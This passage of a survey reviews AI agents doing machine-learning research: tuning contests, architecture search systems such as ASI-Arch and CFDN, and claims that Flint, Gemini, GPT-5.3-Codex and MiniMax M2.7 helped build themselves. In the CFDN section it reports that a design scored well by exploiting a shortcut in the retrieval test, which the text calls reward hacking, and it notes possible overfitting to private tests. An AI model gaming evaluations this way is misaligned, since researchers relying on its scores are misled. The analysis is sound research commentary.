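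The best agent, Opus 4.6, scored slightly better than CMA-ES and trailed TPE by about a tenth of the standard error, which is too little to call a loss. The smaller open model did clearly worse than TPE. When restricted to the 14 settings, it did worse even than random search, because its changes were so small that it stayed near its starting point.

The objection still holds after this correction, though. Opus 4.6 could rewrite the architecture, the optimiser and everything else in the script, yet it did no better than an algorithm that could adjust only 14 settings. The comparison also did not count the time that language models spent generating their proposals, which favours the agents.

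One reply is that people had already done part of the work for TPE. Karpathy decided which numbers to expose as settings, and Ferreira and colleagues chose the range for each. TPE can't add a term to the loss or a new kind of memory unless someone writes the code for it. The agents were also fairly basic and had no tools for looking up papers or analysing code.

The combined method suggests that the two approaches complement each other. CMA-ES ran the search, but in 30% of trials the language model could revise the CMA-ES proposal and see the distribution CMA-ES had built up. In one trial, the model switched to an attention pattern that uses less memory and rounded the batch size to suit the hardware. With Opus 4.6, this method had the best average in the study.

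### Nine objectives instead of one

A broader test gives agents an advantage that a single tuned script may hide. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, turned Karpathy's contest into nine separate problems. For objective j, a harness looks for the program p that solves

minimise Targetⱼ(p), subject to BPB(p) < 1.05 and limits on other resources

The limit of 1.05 is slightly worse than the starting program's score, so agents can give up a little quality to save a lot of something else. Each search gets 100 experiments, with up to ten minutes of training per experiment. Chen and colleagues compared TPE with six agent harnesses that all used Claude Opus 5.

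| Objective (lower is better) | Starting program | TPE | Six agent harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 13.2–17.8 |
| Training tokens (millions) | 399 | 388 | 152–198 |
| Optimiser updates | 761 | 753 | 267–377 |
| Training time (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210–270 |
| Computation per token (millions of operations) | 239 | 100 | 52–84 |
| Peak training memory (GiB) | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.4–1.6 |
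| Memory per user request (KiB) | 33,790 | 17,790 | 1–489 |
| Time to generate text (ms) | 465 | 231 | 50–99 |
| Time to answer a long prompt (ms) | 642 | 295 | 29–181 |

Even the worst agent harness beat TPE on every objective. Editing code allows much more than adjusting a fixed list of settings, as TPE does, especially when the best solution needs a different structure. For example, to reduce the number of parameters, agents stored one Transformer block and applied it eight times, with separately learned strengths for each pass. Recent published work uses a similar design.

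The result doesn't fully answer the objection, because some of the advantage may come from a setting that TPE couldn't adjust. When Chen and colleagues retrained one of the fast programs for an hour, its learning rate hit zero after about 24 minutes, or 40% of the run. In the contest, the same harness needed 240 of its 600 seconds, also 40%, to reach the target. Lowering the learning rate usually makes the loss drop, so the agent had probably brought this drop forward to reach the target sooner. That was clever, but TPE might have done the same if it had been given one more setting to tune.

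A simple search harness that keeps one program and tries one edit at a time also did well. It came second overall with Opus 5 and with GPT-6 Astra, ahead of several more elaborate systems. The hill-climber in FML-bench was similarly hard to beat.

To test whether discoveries carry over between objectives, Chen and colleagues used the winner of one search as the starting program for another. In one sequence, the second search cut computation per token by a third, from 113.8 to 75.5 million operations, while keeping the program at 14.1 million parameters. Another sequence cut the time to generate text by 87.5% while keeping computation low. A third search cut training time from 570 to 450 seconds but made the model 25% larger.

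The gains are therefore often compatible, but starting from an inherited program didn't clearly help the next search. Most of the Opus 5 searches that began from the original program got below 75.5 million operations, and all of them reduced training time to 270 seconds or less. The inherited model was already very small, which may have left fewer ways to speed it up.

Six winners of the three training-speed objectives lost their advantage over the original program when Chen and colleagues retrained them for an hour. After 30 minutes, the winners had used 28–43% less of their target resource than the original program needed for the same quality. After an hour, the original program had a better score than all six (0.9295 BPB, compared with 0.9365 to 0.9765), partly because some of the winners' learning rates had fallen too early.

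Reusing the ideas in a new search worked better. Chen and colleagues gave an agent a library of the discoveries and asked it to improve quality over an hour of training. The agent combined and simplified several of them, and the resulting model scored 0.9112 at the same size as the original. They compared this result with the unimproved program, not with an equally long search without the library, so it isn't clear how much the earlier discoveries contributed.

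## Agents that design neural network architectures

The agents in the pretraining contests changed an architecture only when that seemed the fastest way to improve their score. In other experiments, the task is to improve the architecture itself. Researchers were automating this work long before language-model agents existed, and called it *neural architecture search* (NAS).

### Search spaces designed by people

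In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller described a network one choice at a time, such as the width of a filter. The researchers then trained that network and used its validation accuracy as the controller's reward. With θ for the controller's weights, a for an architecture and R(a) for its accuracy, the controller learned to maximise

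J(θ) = Σₐ p(a; θ) R(a)

by giving a higher probability to designs that did well. As Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, recount, this produced networks that could compete with hand-designed ones, but at a very large computational cost.

Later search methods needed much less computation. Some train a single large network that contains all the candidates as parts. Others use evolution, repeatedly mutating the good designs in a population. Google's Evolved Transformer (2019) applied evolution to language tasks, starting from the original Transformer.

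In all of these methods, people first defined the *search space*, the available parts and the ways to combine them. A controller can choose between filter widths of 3 and 5 only if someone has listed both. Jeong and colleagues cite several studies in which the search space mattered at least as much as the search algorithm, so people had done much of the research before the automated search began.

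### Letting a language model build the space

AgentNAS, the system that Jeong and colleagues built, gives this step to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It works in three phases:

1. The model proposes architectures for a task and sees how well each does after a short training run, for up to 160 trials. The best one becomes the seed.
2. The model divides the seed into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternative modules for each.
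3. A conventional evolutionary algorithm looks for the best combination of modules, in up to 160 further trials.

With every slot full, there would be 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations.

The researchers tried AgentNAS on 17 tasks, such as predicting the result of a chess game from the board and modelling fluid flow. It beat all the published baselines on 11 of them. The seeds alone did so on 10, so the language model's own designs account for most of the success. The evolutionary phase is less reliable. In ten repeats on six tasks, it significantly improved on the seed in three tasks and made the average result worse in the other three.

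Still, the language model tended to stall, and on several tasks switching to evolution then worked better than asking the model for more designs. The researchers attribute this to the model making a fresh guess each time, informed by past results, while evolution systematically recombines parts. Ferreira and colleagues combined CMA-ES with Opus 4.6 to tune Karpathy's script, and the two complemented each other in a similar way.

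The search spaces that the model built were also good. On a task with tiled images, random search reached an error rate of 11% after 160 trials in AgentNAS's space, but was still at 69% after 1,000 trials in einspace, a general-purpose space designed by people. Part of AgentNAS's advantage comes from the strong seed at the centre of its space, but it does automate the design of the search space, which earlier systems left to people.

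But the search spaces stay close to known designs. For the fluid task, three Claude models all proposed a Fourier neural operator, an established design for such problems. Evolution improved only the seed from Claude Opus 4.6, whose space included a lighter version of the central layer. In Sonnet's space, every alternative for that layer worked in essentially the same way. The tasks are also small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and none involves building a large language model.

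### How linear attention works

Two other groups have used agents to work on language-model architectures, and both chose *linear attention*. In ordinary attention, each token has a query q, a key k and a value v. To process a token, the model compares its query with the keys of all earlier tokens and averages their values, giving more weight to the better matches. The model must therefore store every earlier key and value, and the total computation grows with the square of the text's length.

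Linear attention replaces this growing store with one matrix S of fixed size:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ  oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

Each token adds its key and value to the matrix, and a query reads out a blend of the values whose keys resemble it. The matrix stays the same size as the text grows, so the work per token is constant. But the stored values interfere with one another, so the model can struggle to retrieve an exact fact from a long text.

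DeltaNet, a human design, reduces the interference by writing corrections:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

Here βₜ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the matrix returns 3 for a key whose value should now be 5. The plain version adds 5, so the matrix then returns 8. With β = 1 and a key of length 1, DeltaNet adds only the missing 2. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) adds learned forgetting, and its successor, Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), controls erasing and writing separately.

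### ASI-Arch and its 105 architectures

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system in which agents freely write code for new architectures, with DeltaNet as the baseline to beat. The system has three main roles. The Researcher proposes an architecture and writes the code, the Engineer trains the model and fixes crashes, and the Analyzer works out why it did well or badly. The Researcher sees summaries of earlier designs and relevant entries from a library based on about 100 human-written papers.

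The fitness of a candidate is

F = ⅓ [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + judge]

where σ squeezes each improvement over the baseline into a range from 0 to 1. The judge is a language model that rates the design's complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. A third of the fitness is therefore opinion.

The researchers filtered the candidates by training them at increasing sizes, which used about 20,000 GPU hours in total.

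| Parameters | Training tokens | Architectures tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the filters |
| 340 million | 1 billion | About 150 | 105 were state of the art, by the researchers' count |
| 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | Best average 52.0%, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet |

The best of the final five, FusionGatedFIRNet, scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet on the average of 14 accuracy tests, while Mamba2, the strongest human design compared, scored 0.34 points higher. The five designs mostly add several parallel paths for information, such as one for nearby words and one for distant ones, with learned gates that decide how much each path contributes.

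The paper first appeared in July 2025 as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, and its abstract presented ASI-Arch as the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research. Some early readers thought the records were probably random variation. The current version has a more sober title, but its results still partly support that suspicion. GDN, which adds forgetting to DeltaNet, would normally count as an improvement on it, yet here its average over 14 tests is 0.58 points lower. GDN does 6.6 points worse on one test, BoolQ, which alone lowers its average by 0.47 points, about half of ASI-Arch's best gain.

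The five designs also gained less on tests that hadn't guided the search, improving by an average of 0.29 points on six of these, compared with 0.77 on the tests that had. The system stopped candidates only if they trained at less than half the baseline's speed, so an architecture could score higher partly by doing more computation per token. But all five had lower perplexity than DeltaNet on Wikipedia text, a measure that averages over many more predictions than the tests do, so the improvement is probably real but small.

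The original paper also claimed a "scaling law for scientific discovery", because the number of record architectures grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. This result is much weaker than it sounds, since each record only had to beat fixed baselines. If every experiment has a 6% chance of success, the count will grow linearly even when the best design has stopped improving.

*ASI-Evolve* (2026), from the same Shanghai group, reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 architectures, so it seems to describe the same search rather than a replication.

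### Sixteen agents and Context-First DeltaNet

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) makes a stricter comparison. The study used sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with a written profile of about 2,000 words on a different field, such as Bayesian filtering, computer caches or streaming algorithms. The agents kept private notes and could read a shared record of every proposal and result.

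People chose the problem and the baseline, GDN2. They also fixed the depth, the width, the feedforward network (the layers between the attention layers), the optimiser's settings, the training data and the metrics. Agents could change only what the memory stores, how it updates and how queries read it. A candidate's training step could take at most 20% longer than GDN2's.

The team had 80 iterations. In each one, a bandit rule picked an agent, much as AIDE₈₅'s rule picks strategies. That agent proposed a design, and two reviewer agents checked the mathematics and the novelty. If the design passed, another agent wrote the code, and the system trained a model with about 150 million parameters from scratch. The proposing agent then wrote down what it had learned. Some proposals failed along the way, which left 63 full evaluations. The score for design x was

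U(x) = ⅓ [(L₀ − Lₓ)/s_L + (Qₓ − Q₀)/s_Q + (Rₓ − R₀)/s_R]

where L is the loss on text, Q is accuracy on common-sense questions and R is success at retrieving facts from context. The subscript 0 marks GDN2's results, and the s terms put the three measures on similar scales.

### How the new memory works

The best design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), appeared in iteration 68. GDN2's matrix answers each query differently. CFDN adds a vector m that contributes the same information to every query, like a running summary of the context. For each new token, the matrix and the vector jointly predict its value. If y is the actual value (after gating) and ŷ is the prediction, the error is

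δ = y − ŷ

The vector corrects its share of the error first:

m ← m + (c/κ)δ

The matrix then learns from what remains:

S ← S̄ + (1/κ) a [(1 − c²β/κ)δ]ᵀ

Here S̄ is the matrix after forgetting, a is an address computed from the token's key, c is the weight of the vector, β is the average strength of erasing, and κ is a normaliser.

The vector's share, c²β/κ, starts below 1/128, and the limits on the parameters keep it under 1/6. But the vector doesn't fade on its own, so small corrections can build up over a long text.

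Four agents contributed to the design. The linear-attention specialist introduced the vector, building on a published method. A second agent let the model learn a reference point for the matrix's addresses, and a third, with a background in adaptive filtering, added the normaliser. The next revision updated the matrix before the vector, which improved the loss but worsened results on common sense and retrieval. A fourth agent, specialising in predictive representations, responded by reversing the order, which produced CFDN.

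### Matched-compute results at two sizes

Liu and colleagues then trained CFDN and three human designs at about 1.3 billion parameters. The third human design, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), comes from the team behind the Kimi models. The comparison at each size was *matched-compute*, meaning that every architecture got the same amount of training computation, so those that needed more computation per token trained on less text. At the larger size, GDN trained on 100 billion tokens and CFDN on 87 billion. Lower perplexity is better, and the last three columns show accuracy in per cent.

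| Size | Architecture | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | Common sense | Synthetic retrieval | Retrieval from real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | GDN | 35.15 | 64.03 | 42.88 | 16.94 | |
| 150M | KDA | 34.63 | 56.64 | 41.94 | 22.03 | |
| 150M | GDN2 | 34.93 | 54.74 | 43.60 | 25.79 | |
| 150M | CFDN | 33.84 | 52.33 | 43.29 | 29.76 | |
| 1.3B | GDN | 16.27 | 12.04 | 53.73 | 54.99 | 33.17 |
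| 1.3B | KDA | 16.05 | 11.66 | 53.90 | 59.11 | 32.47 |
| 1.3B | GDN2 | 16.05 | 11.22 | 52.65 | 66.86 | 32.52 |
| 1.3B | CFDN | 15.74 | 11.04 | 54.53 | 67.29 | 33.41 |

CFDN leads in every column at 1.3 billion parameters, a good result for a design that agents found at about a ninth of that size. The lower perplexities are the most convincing part, but several of the leads are small. CFDN beats GDN2 by 0.43 points in synthetic retrieval, a difference that the choice of test questions alone could produce. Its lead over GDN2 in common sense is 1.88 points, but GDN2 is the weakest baseline there, and BoolQ accounts for over 40% of the difference. The study used one training seed throughout, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

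The search also overestimated CFDN at the small size. To save time, the search tested retrieval with a shortcut that gave the model the first token of the answer and fed it the correct tokens as it went along. CFDN scored 50.0% on this shortcut, compared with 28.9% for GDN2. On the full test, in which models have to write the answer themselves, CFDN scored 29.8% and GDN2 scored 25.8%. The gap between the two tests was largest on the simplest retrieval task at a length of about 4,000 tokens, where CFDN passed 98% of the shortcut examples and 1% of the full ones. It could apparently continue an answer but rarely start one. This amounts to reward hacking, though the agents may not have intended it.

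### What the ablations test

Liu and colleagues ran an ablation, rerunning the search without certain parts of the team's organisation to see how much those parts contributed.

| Team | Best score U |
|---|---|
| Full team | 1.04 |
| Agents take turns in a fixed order | 0.76 |
| No private memory | 0.56 |
| No profiles of different fields | 0.54 |

The researchers conclude that each part helps. That is plausible, but each figure is the best of more than 60 noisy results from a single search. The full team's proposals also beat the earlier agent design they built on less often than proposals from agents that took turns did (9 of 41 cases, compared with 15 of 46). The full team's advantage is mainly that its best design was better.

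Another rerun dropped common sense and retrieval from the score. The winning design had a much lower LAMBADA perplexity than CFDN (46.4) but did worse on the other three measures. Contests such as autoresearch, which score only text prediction, could easily favour such designs.

None of these experiments removed parts of CFDN itself, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the vector, the reference point, the normaliser or the order of the updates.

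### Where a single agent stalled

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent for about ten weeks as it ran roughly 100 experiments, one at a time, to improve an unusual image classifier. Most vision transformers use attention between the regions of an image, but this one could use it only between channels, the features that the network computes across the whole image. The agent therefore couldn't copy a standard recipe. It kept each change that raised accuracy and undid the rest.

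On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. The first change brought 21.4 of those 26.9 points, the largest architectural gain in the study. It added a feedforward layer, a standard part of Transformers, to each channel-attention block. This counts as a change of setting rather than method, because people had already written the code and the agent only edited a value in the configuration.

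The agent then largely ran out of useful ideas and did not detect this. Only six of the last 29 experiments in the first phase helped, by an average of 0.17 points. The researchers then gave it access to papers and told it that it could change code. The share of proposals that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, but the share of experiments that succeeded rose only from 36% to 38%. The average gain from a successful change fell slightly, even excluding the first successful change. The broader permission still made the agent's work more varied and let it surpass its earlier best result.

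On ImageNet, a much harder image benchmark, 18 experiments raised accuracy only from 77.65% to 77.91%. Most of the gain came from one change adapted from Linformer, a published design. The agent then tried five minor variations of that change, and all of them failed. Its notes included the advice to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but on the next turn it would propose another variation. Lim and colleagues saw something similar in post-training, where an agent read advice to change strategy and carried on as before.

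Safdar and Saadeldin think the rule for keeping changes caused most of this caution, since it makes any agent a hill-climber. Their evidence is one run in which several things changed at once. Their explanation fits the search that produced CFDN, where the step just before the final design made two of the three measures worse, so a strict hill-climber might have discarded it.

People also guided the agent. They decided when to move to a harder dataset, told it to favour structural ideas when it stalled, and later gave it five example directions. It then tried versions of all five.

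### The gap to a frontier model

Training a language model takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, this gives

6 × (1.3 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ ≈ 8 × 10²⁰

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a 2025 model. That is about 30 million times the compute of the 150-million-parameter runs in which the agents searched. Liu and colleagues have tested one larger scale, with about 50 times the compute of the search runs. Grok 4 used roughly 600,000 times as much compute as that larger test.

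Transfer across such a jump is uncertain because architectures may improve at different rates as compute grows. A common approximation for the loss with training compute C is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where E is the part that no amount of training removes. If a new architecture lowers only A, it keeps the same relative advantage in the rest of the loss at every scale. If its α is also slightly lower, the advantage shrinks and eventually reverses. Suppose it starts 2% ahead on the reducible part, A·C^(−α), but its α is lower by 0.002. Over a factor of 600,000, its reducible loss grows relative to the old architecture's by a factor of

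600,000^0.002 ≈ 1.027

which more than cancels the lead. Over a factor of 50, the same difference in α changes the ratio by only 0.8%, which two model sizes with one run each can't reliably detect.

CFDN's lead over GDN2 shrank with size on both text measures. Its WikiText perplexity was 3.1% lower at the small size and 1.9% lower at the large one, and its lead on LAMBADA fell from 4.4% to 1.6%. Its lead in synthetic retrieval also fell, from 4.0 points to 0.4, but on common sense it went from slightly behind to ahead. The shrinking leads could be noise, since there was only one seed per size, but they are still a reason not to assume that the gains would hold over another factor of 600,000.

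The best training settings also change with scale. In the image study, the better option for three settings reversed between a model with 5.8 million parameters and one with 22 million. Turning off Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, raised accuracy by 0.68 points on the small model, but turning it back on added 0.77 points on the larger one. The dataset also changed from ten classes to a hundred, so size may not be the cause. The agent kept its old settings for the larger model and reconsidered them only after the researchers told it to.

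Some small-scale discoveries also work in larger models, including about 20 from Karpathy's autoresearch. Developers can reduce the risk that a gain will shrink at larger sizes by training at several sizes and checking whether it stays steady. CFDN needs such tests at intermediate sizes, with several seeds, before it would make sense to use it in a very expensive model.

### Whether new variants count as architecture research

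Arguably, none of these agents' architectures is an invention in the sense that the Transformer was. CFDN is GDN2 with an extra vector, adjusted addresses and a particular order of updates. When Xu and colleagues asked a language model where the ideas in ASI-Arch's 105 best designs came from, it attributed 48.6% of them to the library of human papers. Safdar and Saadeldin likewise describe their agent as selecting and adapting published ideas more than creating new mechanisms.

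But most human work on architecture looks like this too. Researchers first replaced attention's growing memory with a fixed-size matrix. One group then made the matrix's old contents fade at a fixed rate, and others made the fading depend on the input. DeltaNet introduced corrections, GDN combined corrections with forgetting, and GDN2 separated erasing from writing. Liu and colleagues point out that each of these designs changed one or two things. CFDN is about as large a step as GDN2, so if GDN2 counts as architecture research, CFDN should too.

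This reply holds for a single step but not for the family as a whole. People had the idea of a fixed-size memory, judged it worth pursuing, and spent about six years developing it. The sixteen agents then started from a baseline that had already been chosen, and the rules didn't let them abandon the fixed-size memory or rearrange the whole network. The study therefore leaves open whether agents could start a new family. None of these studies compared the agents with people working on the same brief with the same compute, the comparison that Safdar and Saadeldin consider most likely to strengthen or overturn their own conclusions.

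## Released models that AI systems helped to build

A released model has already been through the large training run that most experiments with agents leave out. If agents changed something in that model, the change held up at full size, whereas nobody yet knows whether designs such as CFDN would. Recursive, Google, OpenAI and MiniMax have each described a released model that AI helped to build, though the evidence for each claim comes mainly from the company itself.

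### Flint and the Eureka Machine

Recursive released Flint, a coding model small enough to run on a laptop, on 21 October 2026. *Introducing Flint* contains the most direct public claim that agents worked on the architecture of a released model. According to the announcement, Recursive developed the model from scratch in less than four months, with a small team in which people worked alongside AI agents. The agents belong to the Eureka Machine, an automated research system that Recursive tested on small pretraining contests in June. Recursive says the system helped develop nearly every part of the process, from data and optimisers to the code that runs the finished model.

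Flint is a *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) model. In an ordinary Transformer, every token passes through the same feedforward network in each layer. An MoE model has many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If there are E experts with e weights each, every token uses k of them, and the rest of the model has A weights, then

total = A + E·e  active = A + k·e

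Flint has 40 billion weights, of which 2.5 billion are active for each token. The computer has to store all 40 billion, but the amount of computation per token depends on the active ones.

Recursive started from a baseline with 35 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, and the Eureka Machine explored different "expert configurations and widths", meaning quantities like E, k and e. Code for training MoE models already has settings for these, so by the test of whether the starting program could express the change, the Eureka Machine tuned an existing architecture rather than inventing a new one.

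The baseline was also a familiar size. Recursive doesn't name it, but the numbers match Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, an open model. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) credits the basic MoE layer to a 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and colleagues. Trinity and the coding model North Mini Code also change the standard attention mechanism by limiting attention to nearby tokens in some layers, but Recursive claims no new mechanism for Flint's architecture.

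Choosing sizes well can still matter a lot. The search cut the active share of the weights from about 8.6% to 6.3%, and a poor choice could have made the model fast but useless. But Recursive writes only that the final design "was projected" to offer the best combination of speed and coding performance among those tested. The projection presumably came from smaller or shorter training runs, so it relied on their results holding at full scale. The announcement doesn't compare Flint with the 35-billion-weight baseline trained on the same data with the same compute. That comparison would show whether the new sizes helped.

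### Where Flint's speed comes from

The account gives more detail about the work after training. *Quantisation* means storing weights with fewer bits, which makes a model smaller and faster but usually a little worse. The Eureka Machine reduced even the output layer, which produces token probabilities, to 4 bits. Recursive says this goes against common practice. To recover the lost accuracy, the Eureka Machine trained the compressed model on answers sampled in advance, with the 16-bit version as the teacher. This took a little over half as many training steps as Recursive's standard method.

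| Part | What the Eureka Machine did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Searched over expert configurations and widths | 2.5 billion active weights instead of 3 billion |
| Quantisation | Found a 4-bit recipe and a way to restore accuracy | 71% smaller, and within 0.7 points of the 16-bit model |
| Kernels | Wrote specialised code for Apple and Nvidia chips | 55% faster on Nvidia's RTX Spark |

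*Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports the 71% figure from Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, and the 55% figure from Nvidia.

A rough calculation suggests that most of Flint's speed advantage comes not from its architecture but from systems code, where the June tests had already shown the Eureka Machine to be effective. To generate each token, a laptop has to read all the active weights from memory, which often takes most of the time. Cutting the active weights from 3 billion to 2.5 billion can therefore speed up generation by a factor of about 3/2.5 = 1.2. The kernels add a factor of 1.55 on Nvidia's machine. Together, these would make generation about 1.9 times as fast, close to the "up to twice as fast" that Recursive claims over similar models. The figures may have different baselines, so the match could be a coincidence.

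### How much of Flint the AI built

The press made stronger claims than the company's announcement. Constantin's headline describes the model as "largely" built by AI. The Argentine outlet Infobae reports that another AI system designed Flint at almost every stage *instead of* human engineers. Infobae attributes this claim to the company, and Socher came close to saying the same when he told Wired that AI had made and improved almost every aspect of the pipeline.

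The written announcement is worded more carefully. An AI system can help with nearly every part of a project while people do most of the work on each part. Recursive does not say who proposed which change, how many of the agents' proposals people rejected, or how often people intervened. People seem to have chosen the goal (a fast coding model for local hardware) and the benchmarks used to measure success.

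There is also little outside evidence about the model itself. Infobae lists Recursive's own measurements of 89.7% on SWE-bench Pro v2, 74.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 54.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The first score is surprisingly high, since the original SWE-bench Pro was meant to be harder than SWE-bench Verified. Ollama labels the scores as reported by the publisher, and neither Ollama nor Nvidia offers independent measurements, according to Digital Magazin's *Recursive Flint in Ollama braucht mehr als 16 GB RAM*. Nvidia vouched for the 55% speed-up, but it is an investor in Recursive. Wired's journalists used Flint for several days and found that it handled programming requests smoothly, though the examples were simple, such as a to-do list and a basic website.

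Recursive soon updated Flint to address a weakness that the benchmarks had missed. Coding agents issue commands in a fixed format, and a command in the wrong format can stop the work. Recursive retrained Flint to handle these commands better. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Code gratis e senza cloud* reports that, by the company's own numbers, the share of tasks Flint completed in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, rose from 67% to 93.5%. Flint's launch scores on the agentic benchmarks came from other harnesses.

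### Whether Flint improves its maker

For the process to be recursive, Flint would have to make the Eureka Machine better at building the next model. It hasn't yet done so publicly. Turing Post reports that Recursive describes this improvement as its next goal.

Flint may not be a good research agent, because a research agent needs to manage long tasks with little guidance. Recursive advises users to split complex tasks into smaller ones and give explicit instructions, because Flint can need more guidance than larger closed models. Flint could still do cheap, routine work inside the Eureka Machine, but what Recursive learned by building Flint may help more than the model itself.

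When Recursive launched in May, Socher said that asking one AI to improve another is just improvement, according to NDTV. In true recursive self-improvement, he argued, the whole process of generating, implementing and validating ideas is automatic. The company says the Eureka Machine covers all of these steps, but a team of people worked alongside it on Flint, and the system being improved was not the Eureka Machine itself.

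### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google's case is narrower than Recursive's and much easier to assess. AlphaEvolve is a system from Google DeepMind that uses language models to evolve programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores any version automatically.
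2. AlphaEvolve takes a parent program from a database, along with other good versions, and puts them into a prompt.
3. A Gemini model proposes an edit to the parent. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a slower, stronger one occasionally supplies better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, and AlphaEvolve stores promising results in the database as possible parents.

The database deliberately keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest-scoring ones, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps agents that did worse than their parents.

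Google used this loop on a kernel for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a language model's computation. The matrices are too large for a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles and multiplies those. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip. Engineers had written a heuristic (a rule of thumb in code) to choose it, and AlphaEvolve evolved a new one. The researchers collected matrix shapes from real use, used half of them in the search, and held out the other half for evaluation.

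The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' version, and this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The two figures together show how small a part of training the kernel was. If it took up a share f of the original time, then

f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

which makes f about 5%. Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would therefore have saved only about 5% of the training time. Large overall gains from this kind of work require speeding up many different parts.

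Even a 1% saving is worth a lot of money on a training run the size of Gemini's, and AlphaEvolve found it in days of automated experiments, where engineers would have needed months. Tiling is systems code, so the change made Gemini cheaper to train without altering its architecture or learning algorithm. People chose the kernel, wrote the evaluator and decided to deploy the result.

Gemini models inside AlphaEvolve sped up the training of later Gemini models, forming a closed loop. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and note that each cycle takes months. A model that finishes training 1% sooner isn't noticeably better at finding the next speed-up, so the gain in this case barely improves AlphaEvolve's own ability.

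AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and a way to simplify a circuit for a future AI chip. In December 2025, Google began offering the system to cloud customers and repeated the figures for Gemini's training.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI made a far more striking claim in February 2026, when it called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) lists what this involved. OpenAI's staff used Codex, including early versions of the new model, to:

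- monitor and debug the training run, and track patterns over the course of training
- analyse the quality of the model's interactions, propose fixes, and build applications that helped researchers compare its behaviour with that of earlier models
- adapt the harness to the new model and find bugs in how it presented context
- work out why the system was so rarely reusing stored computations
- build data pipelines and summarise test results
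- adjust the number of GPUs during the launch as traffic rose and fell

In one example, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the model did per turn than its predecessor. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to estimate how often it asked for clarification, how users responded and how much progress it made. It then ran them on the session logs and wrote a report.

This is useful work, and some of it would have taken a skilled engineer days. But nearly all of it belongs to the "build", "run" and "analyse" phases in Epoch AI's scheme. Nothing on the list changes the architecture or the learning algorithm, and OpenAI doesn't credit the model with deciding what kind of model to train. Some of the tasks, such as managing GPUs at launch, concern a model that already existed. The phrase "instrumental in creating itself" is defensible if it means that the team would have worked more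 slowly without Codex, but misleading if readers take it to mean that a model designed its successor.

OpenAI concluded in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that the model did not reach the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement, which roughly means having the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model below that level could still speed up its own development, but the assessment is hard to reconcile with the more dramatic interpretations of the launch announcement. OpenAI gave no estimate of how much time Codex saved on the project as a whole.

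### MiniMax M2.7

A month later, the Chinese company MiniMax used similar language in *MiniMax M2.7* (2026), describing the model as its first to participate deeply in its own evolution. The report supports this claim for the harness and day-to-day research work, but it doesn't describe the model redesigning itself.

In the main example, M2.7 improved a coding harness for more than 100 rounds without human help, in a loop much like that of AIDE². It found better sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. It also added a check for getting stuck in loops and a guideline to look for the same bug in other files after fixing it in one. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on its internal tests.

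The evidence is weaker than for AIDE² because the tests are private and MiniMax doesn't report a held-out evaluation of the final harness. Some of the 30% gain could come from fitting the harness to the tests.

An internal version of M2.7 also helped MiniMax's reinforcement learning team. A researcher would discuss an idea with an agent, which then looked up earlier work, prepared data, launched experiments, read the logs and fixed code. The company estimates that the model handled 30–50% of this workflow, while people made the critical decisions, but it doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure. An agent could do half of the steps and still leave all the hard ones to people, so the share of steps it handles doesn't show how much of the difficult work it does.

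### What a developer's account can establish

Google's continued use of the new tiling heuristic is better evidence that it works than a benchmark score would be, because a company has good reason to check a change before risking a very expensive training run on it. Controlled experiments on small models can't provide this kind of evidence.

The AI's contribution is much harder to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If V is the value of the finished model on a fixed budget, the contribution is

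V(people with AI) − V(people without AI)

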